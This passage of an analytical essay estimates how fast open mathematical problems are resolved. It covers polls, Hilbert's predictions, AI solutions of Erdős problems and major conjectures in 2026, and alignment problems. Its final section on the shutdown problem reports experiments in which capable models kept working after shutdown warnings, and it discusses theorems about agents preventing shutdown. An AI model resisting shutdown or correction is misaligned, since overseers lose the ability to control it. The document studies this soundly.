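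Gasarch tested the same idea by asking people who believed that P and NP differ to imagine three trusted colleagues telling them that the problem had been resolved, but not which way. Seventeen of 89 said they would then guess that P equals NP. Switching is reasonable for someone who was 88% sure of inequality if a resolution at that moment was more than seven times as likely if P equals NP as if they differ (own calculation). Several people who didn't switch explained that the three colleagues all believed in inequality.

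A mistaken consensus can also delay a resolution. Anil Nerode warned in the first poll that famous mathematicians had missed solutions they could have found because they were trying to prove the opposite.

### Hilbert's ranking

Carl Ludwig Siegel, who came to Göttingen as a student in 1919, remembered a much older prediction from a lecture in which Hilbert ranked three problems by how soon he expected them to be solved. Hilbert put last the proof that 2^√2 is transcendental, meaning that it is not a root of any nonzero polynomial with whole-number coefficients. Constance Reid tells the story in a biography of Hilbert, and Cosgrave's *Hilbert's seventh problem. Gelfond, Schneider* quotes the passage. Hilbert's lectures from 1919–1920, published as *Natur und mathematisches Erkennen*, are the source closest to the event.

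| Problem | Hilbert's expectation | Age in 1920 | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Hilbert hoped to live to see it | 61 | 2026 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | The youngest in the audience might see it | 283 | 1994 |
| Transcendence of 2^√2 | Nobody in the room would see it | 20 | 1930 |

The actual order was the reverse of the predicted one. Aleksandr Gelfond proved a closely related case in 1929, and Siegel soon saw how to extend the method to 2^√2. Hilbert wanted to publish Siegel's proof, but Siegel refused because he expected Gelfond to find it too. Rodion Kuzmin published a proof in 1930. Gelfond and Theodor Schneider independently solved the general problem in 1934, nine years before Hilbert died (Karatarakis and Wiedijk, 2026, *A formalization of the Gelfond-Schneider theorem*).

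Hilbert ranked the problems this way because there had recently been much progress on the Riemann hypothesis, while Fermat's problem seemed to need entirely new methods. Recent progress turned out to be a poor guide to how much longer a problem would take. Ranking the problems by age alone, with the youngest solved first as the random-moment rule suggests, would have put two of the three pairs in the right order, whereas Hilbert got none right. Assuming a constant hazard would not have produced a ranking.

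Hilbert's ranking is weak evidence of how well mathematicians predict. A random ranking of three problems comes out exactly reversed one time in six. People also retell the story because Hilbert was wrong. Correct rankings by other mathematicians would make duller anecdotes, so fewer would have survived.

### Predictions about machines

Some respondents expected computers to help resolve P versus NP. In 2002 Doron Zeilberger predicted that by 2020 a computer-assisted proof would show that P and NP differ, and that date has passed. In the third poll, Ryan Krusinga expected artificial intelligence to bring a resolution sooner than people thought. In *Third Poll on P vs NP and related Questions is out now* (2019), Gasarch doubted that a computer would solve the problem. It is still open, so neither Krusinga nor Gasarch has been proved right. The prediction in the June 2026 blog post, that neither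 people nor machines would solve it in the blogger's lifetime, is also untested.

Other comments were about mathematics more broadly. Bogdan Grechuk predicted in 2018 that within 20 years mathematicians would mostly press a button and see whether a proof appeared. That forecast runs until 2038 and looks much less extravagant now than it did in 2018. Oliver Friedman imagined a neural network finding a proof that people could check step by step without any intuition for why it was true. Friedman was describing P versus NP, but the description fits the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis rather well. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Alpöge found that proof while working with the AI model Claude.

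Aaronson said in the third poll that SAT solvers, programs that search for solutions to logical puzzles, did not seem likely to prove the Riemann hypothesis any time soon. He was right about SAT solvers, but a different kind of program helped prove the hypothesis eight years later. In the same poll, Hal Gabow predicted that P versus NP would be resolved by 2029, because too many smart people were working on it for it to stay open. Gasarch asked in reply whether the same reasoning implied that the Riemann hypothesis would be solved soon.

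## What AI did to resolution rates in 2025 and 2026

AI systems raised the yearly hazard about twentyfold on Smale's list and about fivefold in the oldest issues of the Kourovka Notebook, but each figure is based on only three or four solutions. The problems of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, provide a much larger record. Erdős posed thousands of questions in papers and letters, often with a cash prize for the first solution. Some are central to their fields, while others had attracted almost no attention. AI companies now use them as an informal test of their models.

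### Counting the Erdős problems

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, began collecting Erdős problems on a website in early 2023. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, the site grew from a couple of hundred problems to nearly 1,000 by August 2025, when Bloom added a comments section and a community of professionals and amateurs formed around it. Another tracker, *Erdős problems in the AI era*, has compared saved copies of the database since September 2025.

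| Date | Resolved | Open | Share resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 352 | 640 | 35.5% |
| August 2026 | 565 | 652 | 46.4% |
| 17 October 2026 | 576 | 645 | 47.2% |

The number of open problems hardly changed because Bloom kept adding new ones. Over those 13 months, 177 problems went from open to resolved, and the database gained 176 open ones. If every change of status were a resolution, the resolution rate would be about 25% a year. But in the 20 months before September 2025, when far fewer people were trying AI on the problems, the site recorded 111 such changes. No more than about 640 problems were open then, so the rate was at least 10% a year (own calculation), ten times the 1% estimated for famous conjectures.

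These rates are too high because the database only shows when somebody updated a problem's status, which can be long after the problem was solved. On Christmas Day 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted an AI-generated proof for Problem 333, which he believed was the first Erdős problem an AI model had solved on its own. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had answered the question in a paper published in 1977. A resolution date taken from the website would have been 48 years late. Ten days later Barreto and a friend, Liam Price, used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, and nobody could find an earlier proof.

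Old solutions of this kind are common. In January 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind used its Gemini model to examine 700 conjectures that Bloom's database listed as open. Quanta Magazine reports that the team solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. If the same share of the 177 changes, four in 13, were new solutions, the hazard would be about 8% a year instead of 25% (own calculation). That is probably too low, since the team was searching the literature as well as looking for proofs, but the true hazard could be well below 25%.

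The database can also be slow to record solutions. OpenAI published solutions to many Erdős problems on 6 October 2026, but the tracker shows only one change of status between 9 September and 17 October, so the last row of the table is missing the autumn's results.

### Trials that count the failures

Announcements of solved problems don't show how many attempts failed. Terence Tao complained about this in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians: "Successes are announced and failures are not" (quoted in Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős*). He also objected that companies often leave out what the attempts cost, how much mathematicians helped, and how much of a solution was already in the literature.

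The number of problems attempted is known for both DeepMind's January search and a second trial in May. In the May trial, a different DeepMind team ran an AI agent on all 353 statements of open Erdős problems that volunteers had by then written in Lean. The agent cost a few hundred dollars per problem and resolved nine statements, or 2.5%. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the nine statements came from seven problems, because some problems had several parts or variants. Only four of the seven problems were unambiguously resolved. Whether a fifth was resolved depends on how one reads the word "density", and the other two are still open because the agent settled only some parts or a variant.

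The 353 statements were simply those that somebody had already formalised. For FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark run by Epoch AI, Bloom instead chose the most difficult and interesting problems from the 652 open in August 2026. Problems qualified only if a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. The benchmark contains 68 conjectures covering 65 problems, because two problems needed more than one statement. Bloom estimated that AI had solved only three to five problems of this calibre before then.

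A model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access, only an offline library of mathematics papers dated up to 2022. To succeed, it must write a complete Lean proof of the conjecture or of its negation. Requiring Lean makes checking reliable but the task harder, because a model may find a correct argument and fail to formalise it. The AI-generated counterexample to one Erdős conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

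At launch, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%), and the four other models solved none. The two solutions cost $218 and $247, but the whole run cost about $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution including the failures (own calculation).

Epoch AI then made further attempts with the same model and larger budgets. After more than $220,000 of total spending, GPT-6 Astra had solved five of the 68 conjectures. It solved one in all six attempts, another in all four, and the other three in four attempts out of ten. It failed in all 172 attempts on the remaining 63. Although Bloom had picked all the conjectures for their difficulty, they vary widely in how hard they are for this model.

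Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, also lists the conjectures that anyone has solved, with or without AI. By 29 October there were 17, a quarter of the total, and many came from OpenAI's release of 6 October. This is the clearest evidence of a sudden rise in the resolution rate, because Bloom fixed the set of 68 conjectures beforehand, knew that all were open, and chose them for being hard. In the three months or less that had passed, a rate of 1% a year would produce at most 0.2 resolutions, and the 6.7% a year of the Kourovka Notebook's first decade would produce about one (own calculation).

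### OpenAI's October release

OpenAI published 722 papers on 6 October 2026. The company had sorted them into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), and other accounts treat these as 372 problems. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) reports that an unreleased model had attempted about 4,000 research problems during testing. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

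*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives the fullest breakdown. OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 problems (about 234) as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. A complete Lean proof accompanied 42% of the results. Within four days OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues call normal for research at this level.

If each of 4,000 open problems had a 1% chance per year of being resolved, about 40 would be resolved each year. The 234 full solutions equal nearly six years of resolutions at that rate.

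The comparison is rough, mainly because the 1% comes from conjectures famous enough for Wikipedia, and nobody knows how fast mathematicians were solving these 4,000. A normal year would have brought about 270 resolutions, more than the release contained, if the problems resembled the first issue of the Kourovka Notebook in its first decade, but about 24 if they resembled the same issue after thirty years (own calculation). OpenAI may also have picked problems that looked suitable for its model. Leech and colleagues point out that an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a success rate of 45%, compared with 9% here, so the rate seems to depend heavily on which problems are attempted.

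The difference in timing and scope also makes the comparison understate how much faster the model was. The figure of forty covers a year's work by all mathematicians, while the release came from one model at one company, and several of its best-known papers are dated between 23 September and 6 October. Other people were solving some of the remaining problems in the meantime.

The table compares the release with the smaller trials.

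| Trial | Attempted | Resolved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, January 2026 | 700 conjectures | 4 | 0.6% |
| DeepMind, May 2026 | 353 statements | 9 | 2.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra on FrontierMath Erdős, one attempt each | 68 conjectures | 2 | 2.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra on FrontierMath Erdős, all attempts | 68 conjectures | 5 | 7.4% |
| OpenAI, October 2026, full solutions | about 4,000 problems | about 234 | 5.9% |

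The shares in different rows are not directly comparable because the problems and budgets differed. For example, the result in the third row is more impressive than the one in the second because Bloom deliberately chose the harder problems.

### Famous conjectures that fell in 2026

Erdős's unit distance conjecture was the first historically important conjecture that an AI model resolved. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only very slightly faster than n. Most mathematicians believed him. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced a counterexample that one of its internal models had built using algebraic number theory, a branch of mathematics distant from the problem. A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939, followed on 19 July. Levent Alpöge found this three-variable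 counterexample using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to Adamczewski and Bloom.

The October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, no fast algorithm can find even slightly better approximate answers than current methods do. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) also mentions the unitary synthesis problem, which Scott Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg posed in 2007. The problem is whether a quantum computer can carry out any quantum operation efficiently if it can consult a suitable table of yes-or-no answers. The model proved that it can, although most experts had expected the opposite.

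The Riemann hypothesis was resolved in November, and VP versus VNP three days later. The latter, an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP, is the question of whether some polynomials are easy to define but need an enormous number of additions and multiplications to compute. According to *167 Years, Then a Week* (Herbst, 2026), Anthropic released a proof that such polynomials exist, and OpenAI released its own within hours.

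| Conjecture or problem | Posed | Resolved | Years open | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture | 1946 | 20 May 2026 | 80 | Refuted |
| Jacobian conjecture | 1939 | 19 July 2026 | 87 | Refuted |
| Unique Games Conjecture | 2002 | 6 October 2026 | 24 | Proved |
| Unitary synthesis problem | 2007 | 6 October 2026 | 19 | Answered yes |
| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | 20 November 2026 | 167 | Proved |
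| VP versus VNP | late 1970s | 23 November 2026 | about 47 | Proved different |

This table lists only solved problems, so it cannot be used to calculate a hazard. The waiting times also don't show whether conjectures are being resolved faster, for the same reason that Kang and colleagues' test could not detect a speed-up.

Forecasters had already expected some acceleration. A few days before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, the central estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2035, and a month earlier Tao had suggested 2050 (Häggström 2026, *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*). If each date is a median and the chance of a proof is constant until then, these forecasts imply about 8% and 3% a year (own calculation). The random-moment rule gave 0.6% for 2026. The proof is evidence against all three figures, though one early success is only modest evidence against the 8%.

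Most of the hard problems are still open, including P versus NP, Goldbach's conjecture and the twin prime conjecture. The proof that VP and VNP differ does not settle P versus NP. Four mathematicians used ideas related to the unit distance counterexample to refute Erdős's sum-product conjecture for real numbers. The conjecture says that a set of numbers must produce many different sums or many different products. The version for whole numbers was still open in August.

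At the end of October, 51 of the 68 FrontierMath Erdős conjectures had no known solution. More than 3,600 of the problems that OpenAI attempted do not appear in its release. AI models ranked the problems in ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) by importance, and Leech and colleagues counted results on 90 of the 500 in the October release.

### Calendar years and units of effort

A constant hazard per calendar year cannot describe these data. A model that uses only a conjecture's age cannot either, because most of the 68 FrontierMath Erdős conjectures had already gone unsolved for decades and were only a few months older by October, while the work done on them had changed.

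The effort model, in which the share of problems still open is e^(−cN) after a total effort N, may survive. Machine work can be added to human work:

N = H + qM,

where H is the number of person-years, M is the amount of computing and q is the number of person-years that one unit of computing is worth. In these terms, a quarter of the FrontierMath Erdős list falling within three months means that cN rose by −ln(0.75), or 0.29. At a hazard of 1% a year, cN rises by 0.01 a year, so those months did the work of about 29 ordinary years. For OpenAI's 4,000 problems, the same calculation gives about six (own calculation). The gap may be partly due to concentrated effort, since Epoch AI spent over $220,000 on its 68 problems and a new benchmark attracts other people as well.

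The further attempts with GPT-6 Astra test the simplest version of this model, in which every dollar brings the same chance of success on every open problem. The first run spent about $294 per conjecture and solved two of 68. At that rate, $220,000 should have solved about 19 (own calculation), but it solved five. So a constant hazard per dollar fails, as a constant hazard per year did in the Kourovka Notebook, because the easy problems are solved first.

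Cotton-Barratt's model, in which each doubling of effort brings the same chance of success, does better. Raising spending from $20,000 to $220,000, about three and a half doublings, brought three more solutions, or a little under one per doubling. At that rate, getting from five solutions to 17 would take about 14 more doublings, or more than $3 billion (own calculation). Three solutions are very little to extrapolate from, but nobody seems to have spent anything close to that. OpenAI's newer model solved many of the 17, and Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that the computing for a typical result in the release cost $100 to $1,000.

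Better models therefore mattered much more than additional spending on an existing one. In the formula, q rises with each new model, so the amount of computing is a poor measure of effort over any period in which the models change. A forecaster would need to predict q, which has recently risen in a few large jumps.

The formula also doesn't account for solutions helping to produce other solutions, as they did in 2026. Mathematicians used techniques related to the unit distance counterexample on other important problems within days, and four papers in the October release cite another paper from the same release, on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. Resolutions will therefore come in clusters, as Sempere's reader feared. It also leaves out the loss of some human effort that year. Noga Alon of Princeton, who had solved a few dozen Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he had stopped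 trying because there was no point once AI began solving them. This hardly matters for problems that AI can solve, but for the others H may now be growing more slowly than before, and their hazard could even fall.

### A backlog, a lasting change or selective reporting

The record so far could mean that AI is clearing a backlog of problems that were never very hard. Adamczewski and Bloom say that many of the Erdős problems AI had solved were obscure, and that their solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. A theorem stays proved, as djbinder (2026) notes in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, so a backlog can be cleared only once, and the resolution rate should fall afterwards.

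The Erdős database shows such a fall. The table uses the tracker's monthly counts (own calculation).

| Period | Problems marked resolved | Yearly rate among open problems |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 to January 2026 | 80 | 37% |
| February to May 2026 | 57 | 26% |
| June to September 2026 | 34 | 16% |

The rate more than halved while the models were improving. The amateurs who had produced most of the new results with publicly available models seem to have been running short of problems they could solve. Some of the early changes came from finding old solutions, which would also run out in time.

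A backlog of neglected problems cannot explain the later results. Bloom had excluded such problems from FrontierMath Erdős, and a quarter of the problems on that list were still resolved. In the October release, at least 18% of the attempted problems on the ProofAtlas list had a result, compared with at most 8% of all the others (own calculation). This is weaker evidence than the results on Bloom's list, because the ProofAtlas ranking measures importance, not difficulty, and famous problems have more special cases worth publishing. But neglected problems should be rare among the 500 that AI models ranked as most important.

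The Riemann hypothesis is the hardest case for the backlog explanation to account for. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who concedes that before November one could reasonably have asked whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. But people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the result that would show otherwise. Häggström mentions the reply that the hypothesis must have been easier than expected. In one sense that is true of every problem solved early, but it doesn't help with forecasting unless someone can say beforehand which open problems are easy.

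A problem that is hard for people can also be easy for an AI trained on far more of the literature than any one person could read. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer found his favourite technique in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The technique replaces a curved space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of long-run average behaviour. It was already in the literature, but apparently nobody had tried it on both problems. Many other open problems, famous as well as obscure, may be solvable with known techniques in this way, but no one knows how many.

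It seems most likely that each new model brings a new set of problems within reach and solves many of them quickly, and that the rate then falls until a better model arrives. That would explain both the decline in the Erdős database up to September and the burst in October. The Riemann hypothesis, which says that every nontrivial zero of the zeta function has real part exactly 1/2, also fits this pattern. OpenAI's October release proved that no zeros have real part above 7/8, and Leech and colleagues describe even that partial result as unprecedented. A different company's model helped to prove the full hypothesis about six weeks later.

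On this account, the higher rate will last only as long as models keep improving. The 51 remaining FrontierMath Erdős conjectures will help to show whether the rate lasts. If they are resolved at the same rate as the first 17, about half will be resolved by the end of May 2027 (own calculation). If only a handful are resolved by then, the autumn of 2026 was mostly a one-time burst of resolutions.

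Unreported failures distort the resolution rate per attempt or per dollar, but not the yearly hazard, because a conjecture counts as resolved however many attempts failed first. OpenAI's average of three hours covers only the results it published. If the failures took as long as the successes, each full solution required about 50 hours of computing, and more if the model spent longer on the problems it could not solve (own calculation). The estimates of c and q are therefore much less certain than the existence of the break.

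Unreported failures would bias the estimated yearly hazard only if people chose which lists to follow after seeing which problems had been solved. The Millennium problems, Smale's list and FrontierMath Erdős all predate the solutions counted here. This bias is harder to rule out for the 4,000 problems OpenAI attempted, because it disclosed that number only when it reported the results. If OpenAI published the full list with the year each problem was posed, others could check whether older problems were harder for the model and follow the 3,600 it did not solve.

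## Whether conceptual problems behave like stated conjectures

Nearly all the problems counted so far had a statement that a proof or a counterexample could settle. Bergal offers solution times in mathematics as a guide to open theoretical problems in AI only to the extent that those problems resemble mathematical ones, so the half-life of 117 years applies to them only to that extent. Bergal does not name any AI problems or estimate how similar they are.

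Many open questions in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want, are conceptual problems. Part of solving them is finding the right formal statement, so researchers have no test for a solution that they agreed on in advance. One example is how to build a capable AI system that lets people switch it off.

### Where the likeness fails

A conjecture's age is measured from its first exact statement. A conceptual problem has no such statement when people first raise it, so the wait includes the years spent finding one. Until then nobody can prove anything that would settle the question, and the chance of resolving it in a given year is close to zero. That chance should therefore rise at first, whereas for problems in the Kourovka Notebook it fell from the start.

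It is also unclear when a conceptual problem has been resolved. A correct proof settles a conjecture for everyone, but people can accept a theorem about a proposed definition and still reject the definition.

Researchers may also replace a conceptual problem or decide that it was confused. Suppose that each year they answer 1% of the open problems and replace another 3%. They will eventually answer only a quarter of the problems as first posed. Counting replacements as resolutions gives a half-life of 17 years, while treating the replaced problems as censored gives 69 years (own calculation). Mathematicians drop problems too, but less often. The Kourovka Notebook removed 11 of its first 90 problems in six decades.

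Few people work on alignment theory. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Stuart Armstrong each worked on at least two of the three alignment problems described below. If the chance of solving a problem in a given year depends on how much work people put into it, such problems may stay open for decades without being especially hard. Most are also under twenty years old, so it is too early to tell whether half of them will be solved within 20 years or 200.

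### Vague problems in mathematics

One reply is that mathematics has conceptual problems too. The philosopher Imre Lakatos argued in *Proofs and Refutations* that mathematicians often discover the right statement of a conjecture while trying to prove it. His main example was Euler's formula, V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces of a polyhedron (a solid with flat faces). A cube satisfies the formula, since 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a cube with a smaller cubic hollow inside gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Mathematicians variously called the hollow cube a counterexample, denied that it was a polyhedron, and restricted the formula to solids for which the proof works. Their concept of a polyhedron changed as they did so.

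P versus NP went through a similar stage in the 15 years between Gödel's letter and Cook's exact statement. Hilbert's fourth and 23rd problems never got a statement that everyone accepts.

The difference is therefore one of degree, but the published hazards come mostly from clearly stated problems. In the first issue of the Kourovka Notebook, the shares solved over 61 years correspond to average hazards of about 3.0% a year for definite questions and 0.8% for open-ended ones (own calculation). If conceptual problems resemble any part of mathematics, they probably resemble the open-ended questions, which had about a quarter of the hazard.

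### Philosophy as a second comparison

Philosophers work mostly on questions that have no agreed formal statement. Chalmers (2014), in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, argues that they have converged on the truth about their big questions much less than mathematicians and natural scientists have on theirs. Convergence here means that agreement grows over some period on the questions that people considered big at its start. Today's big questions would be an unfair test, because disagreement is part of what makes a question big.

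Chalmers's main figures come from a 2009 survey of philosophers at 99 leading departments, about 47% of whom replied. Only one of the 30 questions had an answer that more than 80% accepted or leaned toward, namely that there is an external world we can know about (82%). Six other questions had an answer with more than 60% support. The leading answers to the remaining 23, such as physicalism about the mind (57%) and moral realism (56%), had less.

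A single survey measures how much philosophers agree, but it can't show whether their views are converging, and Chalmers would have liked matching surveys from 1809 and 1909. When philosophers at comparable departments answered the same questions in 2020, no view had gained or lost more than 7.5 percentage points relative to its rivals. For a longer comparison, Chalmers sets Hilbert's list of 23 problems beside the questions in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). Mathematicians had clearly solved about ten of Hilbert's problems, while none of Russell's questions had led to universal agreement. The comparison is suggestive but not quite fair, because Hilbert was choosing targets for research, while Russell was introducing beginners to questions that had already lasted for centuries.

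There is another selection effect. Physics and psychology were once parts of philosophy. If fields separate from philosophy once their questions can be settled, the hard questions remain in philosophy, just as hard conjectures remain open. Chalmers replies that the questions settled by fields that separated after 1809 make up too small a share to close the gap.

Chalmers's explanation is that a mathematical proof starts from axioms that hardly anyone denies, whereas a philosophical argument for a strong conclusion nearly always needs a premise that opponents can reject without giving up much. The opponents reject it and refine their position, and the disagreement continues in a more sophisticated form.

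Stoljar, in *Is there Progress in Philosophy?*, disputes the pessimistic view of this record, arguing that philosophers have solved many old problems and then mistaken the problems that replaced them for the originals. In 1641, René Descartes argued that the mind cannot be material, on the assumption that matter is the same thing as extension in space. Philosophers and scientists later gave up that assumption, so his argument failed. In Stoljar's view, the present debate about consciousness and matter concerns a different problem on the same topic. Slezak (2018), in a reply also titled *Is There Progress in Philosophy?*, objects that some controversies about the mind have hardly changed since the seventeenth century.

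If Stoljar is right, Descartes's problem ended long ago, but if it is the same problem as today's, it has been open for 385 years. A half-life for philosophical problems would depend heavily on whether older and current versions are counted as the same problem, which cannot be settled by proof.

### Logical uncertainty

Alignment theory has more theorems than most philosophy, so its problems might behave more like conjectures. One of its oldest problems is how to handle uncertainty about the results of calculations. Under the rules of probability, if A implies B, B must be at least as likely as A. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, this follows from arithmetic, so a perfect reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. Real reasoners need time to work it out, and the rules don't specify what they should believe until then.

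Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, write that the problem of assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical claims has been recognized since at least 1950, when the statistician I. J. Good discussed it. They say a major obstacle is that nobody knows what would count as a satisfactory solution. Researchers had instead listed properties that a good reasoner should have, such as giving a probability of about 10% to the claim that a distant digit of π is a 7.

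Garrabrant and colleagues replaced the list with a single criterion. They treat the probability of a mathematical sentence as the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. The criterion is that no trading strategy a computer can generate reasonably fast can make unlimited profits at limited risk. They constructed an algorithm that meets it. Each day the algorithm combines a growing collection of traders into one and finds prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing. Many of the listed properties follow from the criterion, including the 10% probability for digits of π and consistent beliefs in the limit.

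This precise problem had a waiting time of zero, because the paper that stated the criterion also gave an algorithm that meets it. The original question was 66 years old, and Garrabrant and colleagues call their answer "a partial solution". The algorithm is far too slow to use, and nobody can direct it to work on a chosen question. It is also not guaranteed to give sensible answers about what would follow if, say, Fermat's Last Theorem were false. They also prove that no computable rule can determine in general how long the algorithm will take to assign a provable sentence a probability close to 1.

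### Löb's theorem and self-trust

Imagine an AI system that acts only after proving that an action is safe, and that wants to build a successor with the same rule. To approve the successor, it must show that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. If both use the same axioms, the system has to trust its own proofs in general. Martin Löb showed in 1955 why this fails. For any sufficiently strong formal system T and any claim P,

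if T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T proves P.

A system built to assume that anything it proves is true could prove every claim, including false ones. In the simplest design, each generation has to use weaker axioms than the one before.

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle in 2013. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the announcement of their paper, records that they and others had refined the work at workshops in November 2012 and April 2013. The paper gave technical ways around the obstacle but left open how a self-modifying agent that reasons with probabilities should make decisions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the announcement thought it was valuable to have a crisp difficulty to work on, but conceded that the people who eventually build AI might resolve it as a side effect of something else.

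The precise version of the problem soon lost some of its importance. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he did not prove that probabilistic agents would trust their successors. The paper sketches two such trust results for agents that choose whatever they would have wanted to commit to in advance.

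Their first theorem covers an agent that chooses its whole plan at once. For every plan that involves self-modification, another plan produces the same outward behaviour without it. If only behaviour affects the outcome, the agent gains nothing by modifying itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because the agent makes all its choices in a single calculation and never has to trust a later decision.

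The second theorem lets the agent choose one action at a time, which creates a new difficulty. Suppose the agent will earn $10 for pressing a green button twice, $5 for pressing a red one twice and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will choose red too and earn only $5. The theorem assumes that the agent never gets stuck this way, and Demski and colleagues admit that the result relies too heavily on this assumption. The obstacle was largely avoided within a year, but it is still an open question how an agent can have good reason to trust its future self.

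### The shutdown problem

The third case began with an imagined AI system and a person holding a detonator. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, noted that a system that wanted to misbehave would take control of the detonator, and proposed making it indifferent to the explosion. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, named the broader problem and defined a corrigible system as one that cooperates when its makers try to correct it, despite its incentives to resist. They examined several ways of designing an agent's goals so that it would obey a shutdown button without trying to press it or prevent others from pressing it. None met all their requirements, and they call the problem "wide-open" in the abstract, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in *New paper* (2014).

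Later researchers proved more but did not settle on one statement of the problem. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) tests four requirements and shows that agents that learn their goals from people can fail each one if their model of those goals is wrong. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses five requirements and proves that no single reward function can meet them all in every environment of a broad class. In 2024, Thornley reduced the problem to three requirements: the agent should shut down when someone presses the button, should not try to cause or prevent the pressing, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) uses much the same three.

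Thornley also proved that, under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what would happen if the button stayed unpressed will reliably prevent it from being pressed. One assumption is that the agent cares only about outcomes, not about whether it tampered with the button.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, does not dispute the proof but denies that it shows what people worried about catastrophe need it to show. The theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an urgent request to shut down would give an AI system evidence that continuing could be disastrous, and a system that cared about people's wishes would prefer not to ignore them. A defender of the theorem could assume that the system cares very little about people, but would then have to argue for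 that assumption. This fits the pattern Chalmers describes in philosophy, where an argument is valid but opponents can reject one of its premises.

Thorstad therefore restates the problem again, limiting it to situations in which the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. The restatement also drops the ban on causing shutdown, since an agent about to do great harm perhaps ought to encourage people to shut it down.

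The same kind of dispute affects proposed solutions. Thorstad describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents in small grid games to have no preference between a shorter and a longer life. Their measure of usefulness compares the coins an agent collects with the most it could collect in a game of that length. In Thorstad's example, an ordinary agent presses a button that lengthens the game and collects both coins. The trained agent presses it only half the time. Both receive the maximum usefulness score, but the trained agent collects fewer coins on average, and the loss grows without limit as the number of coins in the longer game increases. Cullen and colleagues know that their measure differs from the ordinary sense of usefulness. Whether they have solved the problem depends on how much competence one is willing to give up.

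Thornley calls the problem more engineering than philosophy, which suggests that experiments could settle it. Thorstad reports a test of thirteen models in which the three most capable continued after a shutdown warning 88% to 95% of the time. In a follow-up, telling three leading models exactly how to shut down eliminated the resistance. But neither experiment gave a model the chance to do serious harm, so people can still disagree about what the results imply for dangerous cases.

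| Problem | First raised | What researchers proved | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty | 1950 | An algorithm can meet the logical induction criterion (2016) | How to reason well with limited time |
| Self-trust | 2012–2013 | Some agents have no reason to modify themselves (2025) | Why an agent should trust its own later decisions |
| Shutdown | 2010 | Agents of certain kinds will resist or fail some requirement (2024, 2025) | Which requirements matter, and how to meet them |

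The three questions have been open for a combined total of about 105 years, counting from the dates in the second column. If each had a 1% chance of being resolved per year, the chance that all three would still be open is 35%, and at 3% per year it is 4% (own calculation). The cases are therefore compatible with the rates for famous conjectures, but also with much lower ones. They are also a biased sample, since a problem that somebody quickly solved or dropped would be less likely to be remembered as an open problem in alignment theory.

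### Whether AI's gains carry over

The AI systems that raised the rate at which open conjectures were resolved in 2026 mostly worked on statements that people had already formulated. Lean can check that a proof follows from its definitions, but not that a definition of shutdown or trust captures what people meant. A Lean proof of Thornley's theorem would therefore not affect Thorstad's objection.

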